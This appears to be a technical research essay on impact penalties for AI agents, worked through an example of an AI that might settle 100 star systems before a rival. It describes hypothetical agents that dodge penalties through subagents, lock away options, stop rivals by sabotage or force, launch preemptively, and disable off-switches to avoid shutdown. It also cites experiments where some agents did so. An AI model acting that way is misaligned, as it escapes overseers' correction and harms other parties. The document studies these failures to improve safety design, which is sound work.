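| Action | Expected share with the action | Expected share without it | Cost |
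|---|---|---|---|
| Build the launch site | 90% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Launch | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |

The costs add up to 0.8, which is also what the launch costs under an inaction baseline, where the expected share is 20%. This holds for any increase in the forecast from p₀ to p₁:

(p₁ − p₀) + (1 − p₁) = 1 − p₀

So the AI can't reduce the penalty for its launch by provoking its rival first. If it foresees the rival's reaction, it expects a total of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and never builds the site.

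The trouble starts if the AI doesn't foresee the reaction. It might build the site for weather satellites, for example, and the rival might misunderstand. Under a stepwise baseline, the AI has then already paid the 0.7, and nothing it does later can change that. Its remaining choices look very different under the two baselines:

| Next move | Stepwise: reward minus further cost | Inaction: reward minus total cost |
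|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.7 |
| Calm the rival until p is 0.2 again, and don't launch | −0.7 | 0 |

The AI does best by launching under the stepwise baseline, whereas under the inaction baseline it does best by calming the rival, since that brings the forecast back to where it would have been. Under the stepwise baseline, calming the rival adds another penalty of 0.7 because the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, so the AI would be penalized 1.4 in total even though the forecast ended up where it started. A measure that ignored decreases in the number of occupied systems would remove the penalty for calming the rival, but the AI would still gain nothing from doing so and 0.2 from launching.

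The robot that leaves the front door open is in the same position. Lindner and colleagues add that wind could blow in and knock over a vase. With rollouts, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards.

Some researchers would penalise the AI for gaining power rather than for its effects on the world. In the comments on Vika's post, Koen Holtman argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seekers with different goals interact, so researchers need models with several players. Turner replied that the penalty shouldn't have to account for other agents' power, and that the simplest workable design keeps the AI from gaining much power. The misunderstood launch site supports Holtman, because a site for weather satellites might give the AI very little extra power and still raise the rival forecast by 70 percentage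 points. Turner's answer better fits his main concern, a single AI that takes control.

### A countdown that is already running

Suppose that p is 0.8 again and that the AI sets an automatic countdown. The probes leave in 30 days unless someone cancels. Setting the countdown costs 0.2 under a stepwise baseline, because the rollout with the countdown ends with 100 occupied systems and the rollout without it ends with an expected 80. On day 29, the AI can still cancel:

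| Choice on day 29 | Expected share | Stepwise cost | Inaction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the countdown run | 100% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cancel it | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

The penalties are reversed because the stepwise baseline on day 29 already includes the countdown, while in the inaction baseline the AI never set one. At the launch site described earlier, the countdown was running before the AI took over, so the inaction baseline included it too.

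Suppose the owners decide on day 29 that they no longer want the launch and withdraw the reward. An AI using the inaction baseline cancels the launch, but one using the stepwise baseline still lets the countdown run, because the penalty is 0 for letting it run and 0.2 for cancelling.

Vika uses a similar case to argue that the stepwise baseline has a fundamental problem. A self-driving car accelerates along a straight road towards its destination and will keep rolling at constant speed if it does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing ahead, where the car has a red light. In the inaction rollout, the car hits the pedestrian, so it incurs a penalty for accelerating even if it later stops in time. Once the car is moving, running the red light is the default, so continuing adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. An inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never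 left, so it gives the car a reason to brake.

Armstrong thought this example showed that an impact measure needs some understanding of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect it has set up, for pigeons as well as pedestrians, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to the pedestrian. On this view, the countdown is a problem for the stepwise baseline whether or not a settled galaxy would be bad.

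The penalty can also miss further damage when the default outcome is already bad. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An AI with a running countdown could likewise load a thousand extra probes without penalty, because the 100 systems will fill up with or without them.

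Replacing the noop with a safe default, such as cancelling any pending launch, would also help here. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default for the car. Turner suggested training a simpler, "dumber" policy to use as the default.

As a compromise between the two baselines, Vika proposes using an inaction baseline but restarting it from the current state whenever the AI receives a task reward. If the reward comes when the probes leave, the baseline doesn't include the countdown before then, so the AI can cancel the countdown without a penalty. But if the AI is rewarded for setting the countdown, the baseline restarts with the countdown already running, and the original problem returns.

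Another of Vika's proposals keeps the ordinary inaction baseline and rewards the AI for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues see several drawbacks. A reward big enough to stop the AI from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm that follows. Some tasks have no clear end state. An AI that keeps collecting rewards also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

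The designers could also reward intervention separately. Tong and colleagues did this in a version of their grid world where a person was trapped in a vat. With only the task reward and the side-effect penalty, the agent rescued the person in 0.3% of cases. When they added a reward based on the person's situation, the rate rose to 99.8%. Someone has to decide what to reward, and people may disagree about that for interstellar probes.

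### Paying to remove unused options

Armstrong also commented that Vika's examples show the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its later choices. Outside games against other players, an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to do this, because it can ignore any option it doesn't want. Armstrong claims that an impact penalty can make an agent give up reward to remove options it would never have used.

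*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how this happens when a penalty depends on what the agent could do. A robot in a grid world is rewarded for reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, which it doesn't want to press. It avoids the penalty by staying at least eight squares from the red button, which forces a long detour. But if the robot can first make itself unable to turn while walking, it can no longer reach the red button, so it can take the short route past that button without a penalty.

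A rocket could create the same incentive. Suppose an AI's task is to launch a space telescope for a reward of 0.3, and its penalty is the increase in its ability to settle the 100 systems. The rocket could carry probes as well as telescopes, so building it raises that ability from 0 to 1 and brings the total to −0.7. The AI can instead give up 0.05 to install a permanent lock that keeps probes off the rocket. This keeps its ability at 0 and brings the total to 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the AI installs the lock even though it never meant to launch a probe.

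Most people would welcome that lock, but letting the AI choose what to lock is dangerous because it has a reason to block only what the penalty measures. A guidance system that blocked flights to those 100 systems would reduce the penalty to zero and leave the rest of the galaxy open.

This argument doesn't apply to the main 100-system example, because the penalty there counts occupied systems, not abilities. Removing an option that the AI would never use changes neither forecast, unless the rival notices and reacts. The same incentive also arises with an inaction baseline, as in the example of the robot with the detour, because it comes from measuring what the agent could do.

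### Launching through a subagent

The same post is mainly about subagents, which are other agents that an AI builds and sets to work. Under a stepwise baseline, an AI that does nothing always has a penalty of 0. Building a subagent could be penalized, but afterward the AI can stay idle forever without penalty, whatever the subagent does.

If the penalty measures the AI's own abilities, building the subagent can also go unpenalized. The robot in the grid world programs its subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability doesn't change while it builds the subagent or switches it on.

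The bare stepwise comparison has this weakness in the 100-system example. It doesn't penalize building a subagent, because that occupies no systems, and it doesn't penalize the subagent's launch, because the AI is idle at the time. Inaction rollouts fix this if they are long enough and correctly predict what the subagent will do. The rollout after building the subagent ends with 100 occupied systems and the rollout without it ends with an expected 80, so the penalty for building it is 0.2, the same as for launching directly. The AI could design the subagent to wait for a signal, but then sending the signal would incur the 0.2 penalty.

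A subagent could try to behave well only in the forecast. The post describes one that preserves the AI's abilities as long as the AI follows the rollout policy, but acts freely otherwise. This works if the AI's actual behavior differs from the rollout policy. With inaction rollouts, the AI is idle in both the forecast and reality, so the subagent can't tell them apart.

Measures of the AI's own abilities remain vulnerable even with an inaction baseline. The subagent can walk past the red button while the robot stays still, and the robot's own ability to reach the button hardly changes. Designers might count the subagent's abilities as well, but then they have to define a subagent. The post compares a subagent with a boulder rolling past the button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and the subagent can't because of its programming, so it is hard to say why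 only one of them "could" have pressed it.

This trick works only if the AI gives up control of the subagent, because anything a subagent under its orders can do counts as something the AI can do. That might deter an AI that wants to direct its helpers, but self-replicating probes fly out of reach anyway. A probe that ignores all further orders would add little to the AI's measured abilities, although it is more dangerous than one the AI can recall. Penalties for losing abilities are harder to avoid this way. A robot that gives its only legs to an independent subagent is still penalized, because it can no longer reach the button itself.

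*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims a guarantee that covers agents that create other agents. It combines five objectives in strict order of priority, with low impact above the task reward, so a penalty of 0.2 would be enough to stop the AI from launching, however large the task reward. The guarantee is about corrigibility, which means that people can still correct the agents or switch them off. It doesn't limit how many star systems those agents settle, and if the low-impact term gives a launch through a subagent a penalty of 0, ranking that term above the task reward won't prevent the launch.

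## Which differences between two settled galaxies the penalty counts

The deviation measure in the 100-system example counts only how many systems end up occupied. If designers also counted who holds them, a likely rival launch would no longer reduce the penalty measured against the same inaction baseline.

Suppose d is the share of systems whose final holder differs from their holder in the baseline. If the AI launches, it holds all 100. In the baseline, the rival holds them with probability 0.8 and nobody does with probability 0.2. The holder differs in both cases, so d is 1 and the AI's total is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The total is the same for every p, even when the rival is certain to launch.

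Penalizing changes in who holds each system has problems too. The AI incurs the full penalty even if it and the rival would do the same thing with the systems. It can also avoid most of the penalty by giving the systems away. If its probes hand everything to the rival on arrival, the holder differs from the baseline only in the 20% of cases where the rival would have stayed home. That brings d back to 0.2, so an AI rewarded for launching will launch.

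Neither count measures what the holder does with the systems. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing β doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if β is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if β is low. An AI penalized for each occupied system would likewise prefer using up everything in ten systems to settling eleven with little disturbance.

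### Measures of what remains possible

Most research on side effects measures what an AI could still do from a given state. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps that a policy π needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. They compare three deviation measures, where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state:

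- Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability is the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), which measures how much harder other states have become to reach.
- The attainable utility measure is the average over a set of goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|, where V_g is the most that the AI could achieve on goal g.

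Relative reachability and attainable utility both compare values in the baseline with values in the actual world, then summarise the differences. Relative reachability normally counts only losses, setting every gain to 0, while attainable utility normally uses absolute differences, so gains and losses both count. Either measure can use either rule, and Krakovna and colleagues tested all four combinations.

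A measure of this kind can distinguish the two settled galaxies only if their state descriptions differ. If the description of a state includes who holds each system, the AI's launch makes the baseline permanently unreachable, so unreachability is 1. If it includes only whether each system is occupied, the world after the AI's launch already matches the baseline in 80% of cases, so the expected unreachability is 0.2.

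Unreachability also doesn't measure the size of the change, as with the broken vases. Without a rival, permanently settling one system gets the same score of 1 as permanently settling all 100.

### The Box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness in a small grid world. An agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and every move loses 1.

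They tried the three baselines with the different deviation measures, here and in the sushi and vase worlds. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of the estimated value of every action in every state and improving it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all over the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

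For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score that the agent never sees, based on what the designers really want. A scaled score of 1 means the agent took the safe route, and 0 means the box ended up in the corner.

Even with the best β the researchers tried for each penalty, unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, no better than no penalty. The safe route still leaves the agent on the other side of the box, where it can't restore the exact starting arrangement, so both routes incur the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline. In the sushi and vase worlds, by contrast, the failures depended mainly on the baseline.

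This way of choosing β makes the successful measures look better than they might in practice. It requires the true score, which the designers of a real system don't have. It also requires thousands of repetitions, which are impossible when a launch is irreversible.

Relative reachability can also become nearly insensitive to the number of systems settled. Suppose occupation is permanent and a state records which of the 100 systems are occupied, giving 2¹⁰⁰ states. Without a rival, the AI can reach all of these states from an untouched galaxy, and each system it settles halves the number it can still reach. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty for settling k systems is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is 0.5 for one system and about 0.999 for ten, so settling the other 90 adds less than 0.001.

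Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, mainly because comparing all pairs of states is impractical outside tiny worlds. Designers could similarly use attainable utility with one goal per system, such as "keep system 7 untouched". The penalty for settling k systems would then be k/100.

### Holding the systems or keeping them untouched

Attainable utility gives an intermediate result for the launch. Suppose the designers choose two equally weighted goals, "hold the systems" and "keep them untouched", and score each by the share of systems for which the AI could achieve it. Suppose also that whoever launches first holds every system, the AI can't stop the rival, and the designers compare the two worlds after the rival has had its chance to launch.

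If the AI waits, the rival has an 80% chance of taking all the systems, which would make both of the AI's possible goals unattainable. In the other 20% of cases, the AI can still choose between holding all the systems and leaving them untouched, so the attainable value of each goal is 0.2. If the AI launches, it holds all the systems and none stay untouched, so the values are 1 and 0. The changes are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. This penalty is larger than the reward of 0.3, so the AI does not launch.

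For any p, the AI gains p on the first goal and loses 1 − p on the second. The average absolute change is always (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5, whereas a losses-only measure counts only the second goal and gives (1 − p)/2:

| Rival forecast p | Gain in "hold" | Loss in "keep untouched" | Absolute score | Losses-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
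| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The absolute score comes entirely from destroying the option of an untouched galaxy when there is no rival, and entirely from the AI's gain in power when a rival is certain to launch. The losses-only score brings back the discount in a stronger form, letting the AI launch whenever p is above 0.4, compared with 0.7 when the measure counts occupied systems.

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. One step after the decision, before the rival has acted, an AI that stayed idle could still launch and hold everything. Its attainable value for holding is therefore 1 whether or not it has launched, and the only change is the drop from 0.2 to 0 in the other goal. Even the absolute score is then only 0.1, so the AI launches.

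Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe the same problem in *Conservative Agency*, using an off-switch as the example. Their agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is only 1 when compared with one step of inaction, because an idle agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is 1/(1 − γ) when compared with an agent that has shut down, which is 250 with the discount factor γ = 0.996 from their experiments. Turner and colleagues fix this with rollouts that continue past the shutdown. For the launch, the rollouts would have to continue until the rival either launches or loses its chance.

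### Counting gains in the AI's power

Turner and colleagues penalise an AI for becoming more capable because its designers need to be able to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an AI that hides from its operators keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise the AI for hiding.

They tested this by changing one feature of their method at a time. The full version, with absolute differences, the stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five of their grid worlds. The losses-only version passed four but disabled the off-switch in the fifth. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with an inaction baseline. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. The pattern depends on how shutdown works. It didn't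 appear in another test world, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

Launching before a likely rival resembles disabling the off-switch, because in both cases the AI keeps options that it would have lost by doing nothing. At p = 0.8, the gain in power accounts for 0.4 of the absolute score of 0.5. If designers leave that gain out of the penalty, the remaining 0.1 is too small to stop the AI.

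However, counting gains also penalizes useful work. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 0.3 for designing a better engine for weather satellites, but the engine would also let it overtake a rival's probes, raising its attainable value for holding the systems from 0.2 to 0.9. The absolute score is 0.35, so the AI refuses the job. The losses-only score is 0. Refusing may be right for an engine that powerful, but the same rule discourages the AI from restoring electricity to a city, which would also make many goals easier to achieve. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another task. The AI should do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

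Later methods differ on whether to penalize gains as well as losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* counts only losses. Overman and Bayati use absolute differences between overseers' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default, so an action that every overseer rates above the default still incurs a penalty.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turn the losses-only idea into a bonus. The AI earns extra reward for each possible future task that it could still complete, but only if a reference agent following the default policy could complete it too. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that the bonus alone never gives the AI a reason to depart from the default.

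When a rival launches with probability 0.8, the general future-task formula treats the outcomes for the AI and the reference agent as independent. Take the two goals as future tasks, with no time discount. If the AI waits, it and the reference agent can both still complete either task only if the rival stays home in both worlds, so the average bonus is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the AI launches, it can certainly hold the systems, while the reference agent can do so with probability 0.2. The bonus is then 0.2 for that task and 0 for the other, an average of 0.1, so the AI would gain by launching even without a task reward. Using the same rival decision in both worlds raises the bonus for waiting to 0.2 and removes this incentive.

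### Who ends up with the systems

Attainable utility measures the AI's own abilities, so the penalty changes if the AI launches but doesn't keep what it takes. At p = 0.8, the four measures give these penalties:

| Measure | AI keeps the systems | Probes hand them to the rival | Probes obey nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied systems | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change of holder | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, absolute | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
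| Attainable utility, losses only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a reward of 0.3, only the penalties of 0.5 and 1 prevent a launch. The losses-only measure penalises the AI half as much for keeping the galaxy as for giving it away. Only the holder count prevents a launch of probes that nobody controls.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that the earlier measures consider only what the agent can do later. Their method adds the expected future rewards of others to the agent's own reward, with "caring coefficients" that set how much each party counts. One version counts only others' losses relative to the starting state.

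The same idea works with an inaction baseline. Suppose the designers add the rival's ability to hold the systems as a third, equally weighted goal. If the AI waits, the rival either holds the systems or can still launch, so the attainable value of this goal is 1. It falls to 0 if the AI launches. At p = 0.8, the losses-only score therefore rises from 0.1 to (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4, which is enough to stop the AI. Even at p = 1, the score is 0.33. At least in this example, counting the rival's losses removes the need to count the AI's gains.

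It also lowers the penalty for handing the galaxy to the rival to (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13, because the rival loses nothing. People who want the systems left alone affect the result only if the designers include them too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach in a grid world based on Minecraft, where agents share tools, materials and a single factory key. In their basic model, the others act only after the first agent has finished. The paper also describes a version where everyone acts at once, which gives an agent a reason to return a tool it no longer needs. The others follow fixed policies in both versions, so none of them hurries in anticipation of the first agent taking the tool.

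### Choosing the variables

Armstrong and Levinstein must also decide which facts about the world their penalty should cover. They sort possible worlds into cells, where all worlds in a cell have the same values for the chosen variables, and ignore differences within a cell. They call this coarse-graining. It is necessary because every action moves some atoms, so without it, making a cup of tea would count as creating an entirely different world.

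If the only variable is whether the systems are occupied, the AI's galaxy and the rival's galaxy fall into the same cell and the penalty is 0.2. Adding a variable for who holds the systems puts the galaxies into different cells and raises the penalty to 1. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn against variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. "Held by the AI" seems to be one of these, because an AI that nobody switches on can't hold anything.

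Designers could instead record whether the rival holds the systems. Combined with the occupancy variable, this creates a cell for galaxies occupied by someone other than the rival. That cell has probability 1 if the AI launches and 0 if it is off, so the penalty is 1 even though no variable refers to the AI.

Adding variables can also weaken the penalty, because the formula uses only the largest gap in probability for any single cell. If the designers add the last three digits of a stock index, with 1,000 equally likely values that the launch doesn't affect, each cell splits into 1,000 smaller ones and the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. For example, halving the sum of the gaps over all cells keeps the penalty at 1.

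They also propose a measure based on a large set of utility functions, which are rules that assign a value to every possible world. It takes the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the expected value of any of these functions, given any set of background facts:

R = max over u and S of |E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X)|

X again means that the AI is on, u is a utility function and S is a set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Suppose one utility function is the share of untouched systems and one possible fact is that the rival has no working probe. Given that fact, the expected share is 0 if the AI is on and launches, and 1 if it is off. The penalty is 1 whatever the value of p, even though this function doesn't depend on who holds the settled systems.

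The maximum can be far too strict for ordinary actions. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. But if the set of facts includes "the election depends on this voter, and he votes for Alice only if he has apricots", the AI incurs the full penalty for making that breakfast.

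Someone also has to choose the utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select a set likely to include everything people might care about, and that designers could add others as a precaution. This relies on the judgement of a system the penalty is supposed to make safe. Lindner and colleagues say that an advanced AI might change how it represents the world to predict it better, and the designers would then no longer control how coarse the description is.

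### Weights and random goals

The absolute score in the two-goal example stays at 0.5 only if the two goals have equal weights. If "hold the systems" has weight w, the score is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), which is 0.2 + 0.6w at p = 0.8. This score is high enough to stop the launch only if w is above one sixth.

Designers could push the score below 0.5 by accident. If they include a "keep untouched" goal for each of the 100 systems, so that the penalty grows with the damage, but only one goal for holding them, the score is about 0.206 and the AI launches. They would need 100 matching "hold" goals to bring the score back to 0.5.

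Turner and colleagues generate goals at random rather than choosing them by hand. They normally used 30, but five were enough in their version of the box world. They explain this by saying that abilities tend to be correlated, so an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually makes many others harder too.

One way to apply random goals to the launch is to give each of three outcomes (untouched, held by the rival, held by the AI) an independent random value between 0 and 1. If the rival is certain to launch, the galaxy ends up held by the rival if the AI waits and by the AI if it launches. The penalty is the gap between the values of these two outcomes, which averages 1/3, just enough to outweigh the reward of 0.3. If the state description doesn't record who holds the galaxy, both outcomes have the same value and the penalty is 0.

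The number of goals also matters. With a single random goal, there is a 51% chance that the gap is below 0.3 and the AI launches. Random goals also make the penalty weak when there is no rival. An idle AI can then choose whichever of "untouched" and "held by the AI" has the higher value, so launching reduces the value it can reach only if the goal favours an untouched galaxy. The average loss is 1/6, so designers would need a β above 1.8 to prevent the launch.

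### Tests in larger worlds

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried a single automatically generated goal in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final state of the green cells with the state they would have reached without the agent.

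Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, attainable utility gave these results:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75% | About the same |

The third task is the only one where the world changes much on its own, because its spawners keep producing new cells at random. In that task, a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state left the agent wandering, usually without earning any reward. With the attainable utility penalty, the agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty weight was large enough.

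These results show that the measure can work outside tiny grid worlds, but they provide little evidence about rivals because the researchers neither assumed nor modelled another agent. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also uses SafeLife levels that change on their own, where the agent has to learn which changes it caused and which come from the rules of the game. A spawner produces cells regardless of what the agent is planning, whereas a rival might launch earlier because it has seen the AI's launch site. No SafeLife level tests for that kind of reaction.

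Some of the research on several agents has developed under other names. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024) note that a 2018 review listed measuring harm among several agents as an open problem. Their framework allows agents to have different learning strategies and planning horizons, and they apply it to a runaway paperclip maker and to pollution permits that companies can trade.

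## When the penalty rewards stopping rivals or launching first to block them

The inaction and stepwise baselines both include the rival's expected launch. The starting-state baseline leaves it out. All 100 systems were empty when the AI began, so every system that anyone occupies counts against the AI. If the AI can also stop the rival, its choices at p = 0.8 cost:

| Choice | Expected share occupied | Starting-state cost | Inaction cost |
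|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Launch | 100% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stop the rival | 0% | 0 | 0.8 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the AI gains 0.8 by stopping the rival instead of waiting, even if nobody has given it a task. This is interference. The inaction baseline instead penalizes the same act by 0.8. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that an agent with a starting-state penalty would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other agents' actions.

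This baseline still discounts launching when a rival is likely to launch. Launching now incurs the full penalty of 1, but waiting incurs 0.8, so launching adds only 0.2, as before. An AI that can't stop the rival scores −0.8 for waiting and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for launching, so it launches. The threshold for launching is still p = 0.7.

Raising β to deter the launch makes interference worse because it also increases the gain from stopping the rival. The β of 1.5 needed at p = 0.8 raises that gain to 1.2, and the β of 30 needed at p = 0.99 raises it to about a hundred times the task reward.

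The occupancy measure also does not depend on how the AI stops the rival. Persuasion, sabotage and a missile strike all leave the systems empty, so each gets a penalty of 0. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post that calls interference "clinginess", points out that other agents anywhere could add to an AI's penalty, so the AI might take precautions "throughout the light cone", meaning everywhere its influence could ever reach.

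Such precautions could themselves require a launch. Suppose the designers count a settled system as 1 but a system that holds only a dormant police probe, like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe, as 0.1. If police probes in all 100 systems can keep the rival out, sending them brings a penalty of 0.1, while waiting brings 0.8. The AI therefore gains 0.7 by launching first, even without a task reward.

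The starting-state baseline has the advantage, Vika notes, of avoiding the trade-off between penalising delayed effects and preventing unwanted offsetting. An AI with its own launch countdown running would have a reason to cancel it, since the penalty is 1 for letting it run and 0.8 for cancelling it. But according to Krakovna and colleagues, this baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change, which isn't true when there is a rival.

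### A reward for launching first

With the two-goal attainable-utility measure, even an ordinary launch can lower the penalty. The goals are again to hold the systems and to keep them untouched, and the AI can't stop the rival. At the start, the AI could hold everything by launching at once, so the attainable value of holding is 1. The attainable value of keeping the systems untouched is 0.2, because the rival will probably take them.

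If the AI waits until the rival has had its chance, both values are 0.2, a loss of 0.8 on the first goal and nothing on the second. The mean loss is 0.4. If the AI launches, the values are 1 and 0, and the mean loss is 0.1. Launching therefore reduces the penalty by 0.3 before the AI receives any task reward.

For any p, waiting costs p/2 and launching costs (1 − p)/2:

| Rival forecast p | Cost of waiting | Cost of launching | Change in penalty from launching |
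|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When p is above 0.5, the penalty rewards a preemptive launch, and a larger β increases that reward. Adding the task reward of 0.3 makes the AI launch whenever p is above 0.2. Counting gains makes no difference, because neither launching nor waiting gives the AI more than it could attain at the start. Under the inaction baseline, the absolute version of this measure prevented the launch because it counted holding the galaxy as a gain in power. Here, the AI had that power from the start, so waiting counts as losing it.

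In the same way, the penalty can reward an AI for avoiding shutdown. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner says that a closely related baseline, the world as it is just before each action, creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. His reason is that the AI is running now and could stay running, so letting people switch it off counts as a large loss.

Experiments conflict on whether an agent with a starting-state baseline will disable its off-switch. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the starting-state version of their agent did. Krakovna and colleagues used an off-switch world that Turner's group had introduced, and their starting-state agents left the switch alone with every deviation measure. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. A launch is irreversible too, but that offers less protection when a rival launch is likely. At p = 0.8, the option of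 an untouched galaxy is worth only 0.2, so the AI loses little of that value by launching.

If the AI can stop the rival, both goals are fully attainable at the start. The penalty is then 0 for stopping the rival, 0.5 for launching and 0.8 for waiting. With the task reward, launching scores −0.2, so the AI stops the rival if doing so takes less than 0.2 in effort, and otherwise launches. Waiting is always worse than launching, and is better than stopping the rival only if stopping it takes more than 0.8 in effort.

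Whether the penalty favors launching depends on how the designers weight the goals. If "hold the systems" has weight w, launching lowers the penalty only when p is above 1 − w. With one goal for holding the systems and a hundred for keeping individual systems untouched, that threshold is about 0.99. At p = 0.8 the AI would still launch, but only because of its task reward.

### Sushi and pallets

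The evidence for interference comes from much smaller environments. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square while a dish moves along a belt towards the customer. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it steps onto the belt and knocks the dish off, so both routes earn the same task reward. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means leaving the dish alone and 0 means removing it.

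With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, and the penalty counts this as an effect of the agent's actions. The inaction and stepwise baselines already include the eaten dish, and all the deviation measures came close to a perfect score under both. Counting gains or discounting states that take longer to reach made little difference.

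With unreachability, the agent also left the dish alone under the starting-state baseline, but only because it can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't influence its choices. In the 100-system example, the result depends on what a state records. If it records only which systems are occupied, and occupation is permanent, expected unreachability is 0.8 for waiting, 1 for launching and 0 for stopping the rival, so the AI stops the rival. If it also records something that nobody can reverse, such as the date, unreachability is again 1 for all three choices. The AI then has no reason to stop the rival, but it also launches for any positive reward.

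Turner and colleagues found interference in a different environment, where a pallet moves towards a person and stops if the agent touches it. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal square, but the version with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to block the pallet. All the other versions, and an ordinary agent without a penalty, let it pass. They explain that the starting-state baseline assumes the world already suits the designers' goals when the agent begins, whereas the inaction baseline assumes it will come to suit them if the agent stays out of the way. Neither assumption clearly holds when a rival may be about to settle the galaxy.

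### A formal test for interference

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define interference by setting the task reward to 0, so that the agent receives only the side-effects term. The agent has an interference incentive if any policy then scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing. By this definition, a preemptive launch can be interference even if the AI never touches the rival. In the two-goal case with the starting-state baseline, launching scores 0.3 higher than waiting, with no task reward.

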